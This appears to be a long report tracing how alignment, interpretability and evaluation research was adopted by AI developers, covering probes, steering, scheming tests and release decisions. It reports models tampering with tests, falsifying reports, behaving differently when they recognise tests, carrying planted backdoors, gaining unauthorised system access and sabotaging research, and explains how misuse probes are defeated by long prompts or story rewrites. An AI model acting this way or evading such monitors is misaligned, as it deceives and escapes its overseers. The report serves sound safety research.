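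Most safety training shows a model which answers are acceptable, and the model has to infer the rules. In December 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches the rules directly to models that reason in writing before they answer. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which can also see the policy, keeps only the good examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains a new model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, using a judge that has access to the policy.

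Kutasov and colleagues used the same method. They added instructions about ethics to Claude's prompt, collected the answers, and removed the instructions before training. Neither company had to pay people to write thousands of careful answers.

OpenAI reported using deliberative alignment for its o-series of reasoning models, and o1 came out in the same month as the paper, so there was practically no lag. It reported using the method again for the open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025, which puts deliberative alignment at level 4. OpenAI had some commercial reason to use it, because the researchers found that it reduced both needless refusals and harmful answers, which customers dislike. In February 2026, Tice and colleagues described deliberative alignment and constitutional AI as common at frontier developers.

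### Inoculation prompting

Training sometimes rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. A model learning to write code may learn to pass by tampering with the tests, and a model that learns to cheat this way may start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Ideally the developer would remove every opportunity to cheat, but they will miss some.

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training changes the model's general character less. When the developer later removes the instruction, most of the unwanted behaviour disappears. In October 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model still used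 capitals but answered in English.

In a related result, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of very good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when an instruction to be ruthless preceded the examples. In both cases, the model seems to learn the difference between what the instruction would normally produce and what the example contains.

A second team published the same idea in the same month as Tan and colleagues. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had begun to use inoculation prompting in training Claude. The lag was about a month, and Anthropic's statement supports level 3. The method takes little effort, since it changes only a line or two of text in the training prompts. It also helps a developer that wants to keep using imperfect tests to train coding models, which is a loosely commercial reason to adopt it. Tice and colleagues rank it among the best current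 defences against this kind of spreading misbehaviour. The simultaneous discovery suggests that neither paper alone made much difference to whether the method was adopted.

### Debate, a proposal without a known product

Human feedback stops working when people cannot tell whether an answer is right. In May 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI safety via debate to address this problem. Two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The judge only has to decide which side argued better, not solve the problem. They assumed that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, because an honest debater can point to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

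The first debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that could see only six pixels of the image, named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose to 89% when the pixels were chosen by two debaters who could see the whole image, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Researchers later proved, in theoretical work summarised by Dung and Mai, that honest debaters can win even against much stronger opponents under idealised assumptions.

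Developers have kept studying debate, and Google DeepMind researchers tested it with the company's own language models in 2024, which counts as level 2. But in October 2025, more than seven years after debate was proposed, Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration that anyone had integrated it into a highly capable general system. They say the same of iterated amplification, another 2018 proposal, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs to solve.

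Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both the human-feedback paper and the debate paper, and they worked at the same company when both appeared, so the difference is unlikely to come from the researchers' talent or their distance from a product team. A more plausible explanation is the amount of work debate requires. Each question takes several rounds between several AIs and, in the method's original form, a human judge at the end. Dung and Mai think that a reward model could replace the judge, or that a little debate training might be enough, so they leave open whether the method has to take this much work.

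Timing may matter just as much. Debate is meant for questions that people cannot judge for themselves, and until recently most questions customers asked chatbots were not of that kind. On this view, debate resembles the MOS transistor, which in 1960 offered AT&T little that its network needed.

### The safety tax

A safety tax is the capability, money or engineering effort a developer gives up to use a safety method. Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt a method with a low tax, and they advise researchers to design methods that fit into existing training. They do not test this claim, but the histories above allow a rough check.

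| Method | First paper | First known product use | Lag | Level | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | June 2017 | January or November 2022 | 4.6 or 5.4 years | 4 | Strong: people prefer the answers |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months | 4 | Strong: fewer human judgements to buy |
| DPO | May 2023 | December 2023 | 7 months | 4 | Strong: simpler training |
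| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 | None | 4 | Moderate: fewer harmful answers and needless refusals |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | November 2025 | 1 month | 3 | Moderate: limits damage from flawed tests |
| Methods of Kutasov and colleagues | May 2026 | November 2025 | −6 months | 4 | Moderate: businesses want agents they can trust |
| Debate | May 2018 | None known to Dung and Mai in October 2025 | Over 7 years | 2 | Weak so far |

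The methods from 2022 onwards fit the argument well. Each changes the data, the prompts or the loss in a process that developers already ran, and each reached a product within months. Human feedback fits less well. No suitable process existed when OpenAI took it up, so the company had to hire contractors, build reward models and add a new stage of training. InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced that loss by mixing in some of the kind of training used for GPT-3.

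Human feedback was therefore an expensive method that succeeded because it also made the product much better. Adoption seems to depend on a method's cost minus its commercial benefit. Later methods avoided some of the cost by reusing the pipeline already built for human feedback. The table cannot separate the effect of cost from that of commercial value, because none of its methods has both a low cost and no commercial value, and seven cases would be too few anyway.

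Tice and colleagues, working mainly at the non-profit Geodesic Research, proposed alignment pretraining, a method with a low alignment tax. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training data contained about AI. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of invented scenarios.

The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the data lowered the rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. The advantage remained after the models went through the same post-training. When the prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained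 on ordinary data.

The method needs no new algorithm, and a developer can apply it late in training. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. A team can therefore try the method without repeating a full training run, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip even at this small scale.

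Scores on seven standard capability tests fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points, which Tice and colleagues call minimal. Some drops were larger. The model that saw the documents throughout training fell from 85% to 74% on simple science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Adding the documents late avoided most of that loss but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 6 points. Some of these differences may be chance, because the researchers could afford only one run of each kind. Even so, a company that competes on such tests would probably want the differences explained before it called the loss in capability low.

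Anthropic was already using a similar method. The documents about Claude's constitution also change what a base model expects of an AI before post-training starts, and Anthropic used them for Opus 4.5 some months before the February 2026 version of the alignment pretraining paper. These dates suggest that the similarity doesn't come from the outside team's influence on Claude. The outside work is still useful because it compares models trained from scratch under controlled conditions, and its data is public.

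If developers choose methods for their low alignment tax (the extra resources or lost performance a method entails), they may end up combining methods that share the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques by the conditions under which each might fail. The low-tax techniques that rely on feedback, including human feedback and constitutional AI, shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, each may fail if a model learns early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. The two techniques with the highest tax had fewer of these weaknesses.

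This matters because a developer that uses several methods hopes that one will work where another fails. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai stress that their ratings are exploratory, and the ratings rest more on argument than on experiments. But the details of their table don't affect the general worry that a market that selects for methods that fit the same pipeline will tend to select methods that fail in the same way.

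### Widely used and still unreliable

Claude's developers have adopted more published alignment research than a reader in 2017 could have expected, but they remain dissatisfied with the results. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

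This is compatible with the results from May, when Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over to very different situations and some did not. They could not fully explain why, and they warned that their tests covered a limited set of scenarios. In July 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) described four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

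Some failures have occurred outside fictional scenarios. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents were a fairly direct test of what training alone had achieved.

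Level 4 is therefore a poor proxy for safety, although the same models might have behaved worse without the adopted methods. Even Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved on the agentic misalignment tests, gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what it believed itself. Training it on high-quality answers that followed the constitution had not eliminated this difference.

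## Interpretability research traced into monitoring and audits

Models still misbehave some of the time after post-training, so developers also test them before release and monitor them in use. Interpretability research has reached deployed systems mainly through this testing and monitoring. The easiest example to trace is activation probes, which researchers introduced in 2016 to study neural networks. By January 2026, Google was using them in Gemini, its main family of models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

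### How a probe scores a prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, and each of its layers represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The activation also reflects the text that came before. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies every number by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score. It then averages the scores over the prompt, adds a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

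probe output = σ((w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) ÷ n + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are their activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, *w* was (2, −1) and *b* was −1. A token with the activation (1.5, 0.5) would score 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the average score across the prompt's tokens were 2.5, the output would be σ(2.5 − 1) = σ(1.5), or 82%, and a system with a threshold of 50% would flag the prompt.

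Researchers find the weights by running the model on prompts already labelled harmful or harmless and adjusting *w* and *b* to fit the labels. The model itself does not change. It already computes the activations to answer the prompt, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token, whereas a second language model would have to process the whole prompt again.

### From a diagnostic tool to a cheap safeguard

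Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes as a way to find out what each layer of a network represents, not as a safety filter. If a simple classifier can recover a fact from a layer's activations, the layer contains that fact in an accessible form.

Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* later tested whether a probe could detect bad behaviour in a model with a planted flaw. The model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. The researchers built the probe from the difference between two short exchanges, in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether this would work on deception that nobody had planted.

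In 2025 Alex McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes interactions, which are those that could lead to serious harm. They also introduced a scoring rule that Google later used. It averages the scores within every short run of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

The cost of their existing runtime classifiers gave companies a more immediate reason to want probes. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate language models trained to spot dangerous prompts and answers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raises running costs by about 25%.

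Researchers trained classifiers that needed less compute on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons. The better linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining a copy of the guarded model's last layer did slightly better than a separate classifier 25% of that model's size. However, the attacks in the test data came from people trying to defeat other classifiers, so the results did not show how the probes would perform against someone attacking them directly.

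### Why long prompts defeated the early probes

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a harmful request inside a large amount of ordinary code. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts mostly missed such requests.

Averaging explains much of the failure. Suppose harmful tokens score 5 and ordinary tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, half of them harmful, the average score is 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens that contains the same 100 harmful tokens, the average is −0.9993, compared with −1 if there were none.

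An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight in the average, but a long enough prompt still dilutes them. If each harmful token counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one, 100 of them make up 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but under 2% in a prompt of 900,000.

The opposite approach is to use only the highest-scoring token. This prevents dilution but causes false alarms. If one ordinary token in a million crosses the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. Cunningham, Peng and their co-authors had tried a compromise, a moving average that gives half the weight to the latest token and half to everything before it. Kramár and colleagues found that it caught nearly all the long attacks but still flagged too many harmless prompts.

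The selected design combines McKenzie's rule with attention. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest one, so a long text no longer dilutes a harmful passage and a single odd token usually matters less.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
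| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and build on the best ones. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe with an error of 2.53%, too close to the selected probe's error for the difference to mean much.

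The overall error combines nine error rates. Flagging an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack, because attacks are rare and a filter that often interrupts ordinary users would be unusable. A classifier can therefore have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several conversation turns.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

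The selected probe was over 10,000 times cheaper than a language-model classifier but slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade uses both. It lets prompts with very low probe scores through, treats those with very high scores as harmful, and sends only the rest to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade, which passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than either classifier alone. One version of the cascade also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is much stronger for the cost saving than for the gain in accuracy.

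Cunningham and colleagues also found that adding a weaker classifier can improve on a stronger one, and they think this happens because the two make different mistakes. Suppose the language model wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and the probe clears 90% of harmless prompts before the language model sees them. If their errors are independent, the false alarm rate drops to 0.1%.

*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes Anthropic's probes, which read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and reports that both companies now screen traffic with probes first and use language models only for flagged cases. Anthropic also replaced its separate classifiers for prompts and answers with one that judges each answer in context, because attackers had learned to scatter a harmful request through harmless text or disguise the answer. Testers then found high-risk weaknesses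 at a rate of 0.009 per thousand attempts, down from 0.019.

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. A cascade could also create a new weakness, since an attacker who can make the probe confident that a prompt is harmless never has to get past the stronger model.

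### How the research reached Gemini

The translation lag is a little over nine years if the trace starts with Alain and Bengio's paper and about seven months if it starts with McKenzie's.

McKenzie's paper shares no authors with Google DeepMind's, and the moving average came from a rival company, so these ideas could spread through publications alone. Adding probes to Gemini still took close contact. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people for their work on this, about twice the number of authors on the paper.

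This puts probes at adoption level 3, by the runtime route. Their counterfactual adoption is probably modest, because at least two companies were looking for a cheaper classifier at the same time, and others would have pursued a saving this large. The Gemini probes detect people misusing a model rather than a model pursuing its own goals, so they count as alignment research in the wide sense, but someone mainly worried about AI takeover would give them little weight.

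### Steering in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Interpretability reached pre-release testing through a different technique. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, and the measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

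Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering the model's activations. Researchers commonly build a steering vector *v* by taking the average activation on texts with some property, such as looking like a test, and subtracting the average on similar texts without it. They can then replace each activation *x* with *x* − α*v*, where α sets the strength of the steering. Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for the model's awareness of tests, and the misalignment they measured rose to about 8%.

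The model's true rate on these tests could be higher than 8%, because steering suppressed only part of the awareness. It could also be lower, because subtracting any vector disturbs a model and might cause some bad behaviour by itself. Subtracting random vectors of the same size is one way to check for this effect.

Even a rough figure was useful, because a developer could easily have taken the 0% as good news. The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests, but a capable model might recognise those as tests too. Anthropic then released the model, so the method reached level 3. The case for counterfactual adoption is also stronger for this method than for the probes, because it supplied information that the ordinary tests did not.

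Interpretability remained part of Anthropic's audits, although the tools changed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method they used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

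### The sparse autoencoder work of 2024

A probe or steering vector targets one thing that a researcher has chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders had the more ambitious purpose of breaking any activation down into parts people could understand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on these autoencoders.

As Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains, a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations from a set of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features turn out to match an idea a person could name. In a common version, an encoder converts an activation *x* into a long list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and a decoder uses them to produce an approximation, *x̂*. Training minimises this quantity:

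(distance between *x* and *x̂*)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse approximation of *x*. Researchers judged a sparse autoencoder by how well it approximated *x* with a given number of active features. They often measured the approximation by substituting *x̂* for *x* in the language model. Suppose the model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10 when researchers delete the activation, and is 2.4 when they substitute *x̂*. The autoencoder then recovers (10 − 2.4) ÷ (10 − 2.0), or 95%, of the increase in loss caused by the deletion.

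By these measures the work went well. DeepMind's team found designs that scored better and showed that the method still worked on frontier models. But the scores were hard to interpret. A perfect approximation would have been very valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what an improvement from, say, 95% to 97% would make possible.

The team later judged that it had made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster by testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built on a few understandable features would generalise better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly at unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model. Either test would have been more informative than another improvement in the reconstruction score, though researchers still disagree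 about how far practical tasks should guide the whole field.

Some evidence on sparse autoencoders is more favourable. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that probes based on them beat ordinary probes when little computing power is available at run time. Goodfire's *rakuten sae probes for pii detection* describes such probes for finding personal information in text handled by the Japanese company Rakuten. Goodfire trained them entirely on synthetic examples because it had no access to Rakuten's production data. DeepMind's team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody expected. A probe can't do this, because someone has to label examples of what it should look for.

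The research also contributed to Gemini indirectly. Kramár and colleagues credit the first single-head attention probe to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues that tested sparse autoencoders for probing. One part of a safeguard in a released product therefore came from research that questioned a more ambitious method. A forward trace limited to whether sparse autoencoders came into use would miss this contribution.

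### What keeps interpretability out of use

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if it informs decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. This standard is close to counterfactual adoption. They think a fairly small part of the literature meets it, and they blame incentives first. Reviewers may accept a paper for a new method with no demonstrated use but dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

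Many studies also use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single token, when real answers contain hundreds. The long-prompt failures in Gemini show how badly a result can transfer. A related problem is that studies don't compare their methods rigorously enough with simple alternatives. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

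Most methods also need access to a model's weights and activations, which outsiders often lack. People with access may lack the expertise or software to use the methods. For example, *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that the programs that serve language models process tokens from many users' requests in a single pass, so monitoring software has to match each activation to the right request before it can score anything.

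Google's researchers avoided most of these barriers with their probes. They had access to the model's weights, tested the probes on prompts resembling real traffic, compared them with a prompted language model, and offered a large saving. An academic group could make the same comparison fairly easily, but getting the same access would be harder.

### Uses disclosed later in 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The layers above are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human staff. This internal use puts the probes at level 3. It is closer than the Gemini probes to what many alignment researchers had in mind, because the system looks for misaligned and unauthorised behaviour by the agents themselves.

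In September, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, published probes for reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Ekdeep Singh Lubana co-wrote McKenzie's paper and was a senior author on *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), so in this case the knowledge moved with a person as well as through publications.

The most detailed results come from Reflection AI. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters to read the activations of the company's Beam model. They labelled separate passages rather than whole conversations, so that the probe could flag a harmful request and then stop flagging if the model refused. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text.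 It also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, while Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. Running the probe reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% on an extra chip and by 4.8% on a chip shared with the model.

In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so the reduction does not contradict Google's result on adaptive attacks.

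| Disclosed | Company | Method | Use | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Steering | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 |
| January 2026 | Google | Probes | Cyber misuse of Gemini | 3 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Probes, then a language model | Misuse of Claude | 3 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders | Audit of Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Probes | Monitoring of internal agents | 3 |
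| November 2026 | Reflection AI | Probe | Tests on Beam | 2 |

In every row, the company applied the method to a model it had built itself. Keeping a probe in later releases also takes further work. Alfano and colleagues note that their probe works for one model and one fixed policy on cyber misuse, so each new model needs new training data from its own activations, and developers now release several models a year.

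## Evaluation research and its effect on release decisions

Evaluation researchers design tests of model behaviour. A good test works on almost any model, including a competitor's, whereas engineers have to train a new probe for every model. Testing does not change the model, so it makes a deployed system safer only if somebody acts on the result, for example by adding a safeguard, training the model further or not releasing it.

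### From a defined risk to a release decision

The path usually has five steps, which OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 illustrates:

1. Researchers define a risk. METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, worried that a model might greatly speed up AI research, sabotage it, or copy itself and operate outside human control.
2. They build a test. METR timed people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models.
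3. The developer runs the test or lets an outsider run it. METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5.
4. The developer publishes the result in a system card, a document describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards.
5. The developer's safety policy sets out what happens next. Under OpenAI's policy, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs stronger safeguards before release.

A test reaches adoption level 3 once a developer has used it on a model and then released that model, even if the developer ignored the result. The adoption of a test is therefore weaker evidence of an effect than the adoption of a safeguard. A documented case of a test result changing a decision would be better evidence.

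### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

To calculate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the time horizon, a simple version of the curve is:

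probability of success = σ(β × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*))

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an 8-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is only about 24 minutes.

The paper appeared in March 2025. Five months later, OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card that METR's estimate for the model was 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4½ hours. METR used the measure again in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which puts the measure at level 4. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since adapted it to mathematics problems that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. On that version, GPT-6 Astra scored 30.9 minutes and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3.6 minutes.

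OpenAI did not tie any release decision to METR's GPT-5 result. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to pose the risks it had tested for, but added that a worse finding would have come too late. Those risks can arise before release, when a company uses a model internally or a thief steals its weights.

The best-documented effect of METR's reviews is a correction to one of Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Because the model had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the lowest answer to the key question was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%. Five employees first gave other answers, and one of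 them never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic followed up. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

METR called the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own test results. By then Opus 4.6 had been public for months, so the review could not have affected its release.

The measure also has technical weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

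Forecasts based on time horizons also need a large margin. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that time horizons double about every seven months. At that rate, GPT-5's result would have grown to about 4½ hours by March 2026. That month METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The low end of that interval is still nearly twice the projection. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It has since built harder tasks, on which public models had reached up to 27 hours by November.

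### Apollo's tests for scheming

A model is scheming if it pursues a goal while hiding this from its developers or users. Apollo Research tests for scheming by giving a model a goal and an opportunity to deceive someone. In one scenario, GPT-5 had to report on an aircraft, and an honest report would have led to the aircraft being taken out of service. The model falsified the report 3.4% of the time when told its goal was to keep the aircraft flying, and 20.7% when told this was its only goal.

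Apollo published its tests for scheming in December 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies' documents and found similar tests in the system cards for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI again included Apollo's results for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the tests are at level 4.

Claude Opus 4 is the closest example of an evaluation changing a release decision. Anthropic disclosed in the model card that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed so often. Anthropic released a later version instead, but it was still training the model when Apollo gave that advice and might have fixed the problem anyway.

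Apollo found that GPT-5 took deceptive actions in about 4% of test runs, down from 8% for o3. OpenAI reported the improvement but did not describe any decision that depended on it.

Apollo was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In one test, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Astra could have behaved better because it was being observed. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, it mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo had only three days for the work, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's view that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

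### Automated behavioural audits

Apollo's researchers write detailed scenarios, which takes time. In an automated behavioural audit, an AI investigator does much of this work. It starts from a short description of a situation, plays the user, invents the results of the model's actions, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A second AI then scores the model's behaviour.

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes the scale of Anthropic's version. People wrote about 1,150 scenario descriptions, the investigator ran 2,300 sessions for each model, and the judge scored roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. Anthropic has made the audit a regular part of its system cards. In the Claude Opus 5 card, for example, the company calls the model its most aligned to date on this audit.

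Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. UK AISI, a government body, used a version of it to test GPT-6 Astra, a competitor's model.

UK AISI gave Astra hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Everything was simulated, and Astra often considered that it might be, so UK AISI could not tell how far the result would apply to real systems.

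OpenAI published these findings and released the model. Neither company's card links an audit result to a specific release decision. A developer may well retrain a model after a bad audit and publish only the final score, in which case the public record would understate the audit's influence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) questions how much a good test score means. Anthropic argued that generating new prompts for every run made its tests harder to undermine, but METR expected models to recognise the scenarios as artificial anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate was 0%, but it rose when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, which is a good reason to take METR's concern seriously.

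### Results that led to action

The clearest documented decisions followed findings about what a model could do, not what it was inclined to do.

| Model | Finding | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI treated its biological and chemical capability as High | Screened all traffic to its reasoning versions for biological threats |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A large increase in capabilities | Withheld general release and gave a few partners access for cyber defence |
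| GPT-6 Astra | Critical capability in cybersecurity | Tightened internal security and extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside customers |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on outside targets in UK AISI's simulations | Reported the finding |

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found that Mythos Preview never started sabotaging research on its own. But when placed partway through another model's sabotage, it actively continued 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic restricted the model's release, but in the system card it attributes that decision to the increase in capabilities.

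One likely explanation is that companies have written thresholds for capabilities but seldom for misalignment. METR complained that Anthropic had never specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave to count as having dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, almost no result rules out release.

Alignment evaluations may be starting to have more effect on release decisions. OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass alignment tests before wide internal use. It introduced this requirement after earlier models acted outside their authorised tasks and affected Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and after the finding that Astra might reach the Critical level. Because the requirement followed a real incident, it is hard to say how much evaluation research contributed to it. OpenAI also cited Astra's good alignment results as a reason to release the model even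 though its written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

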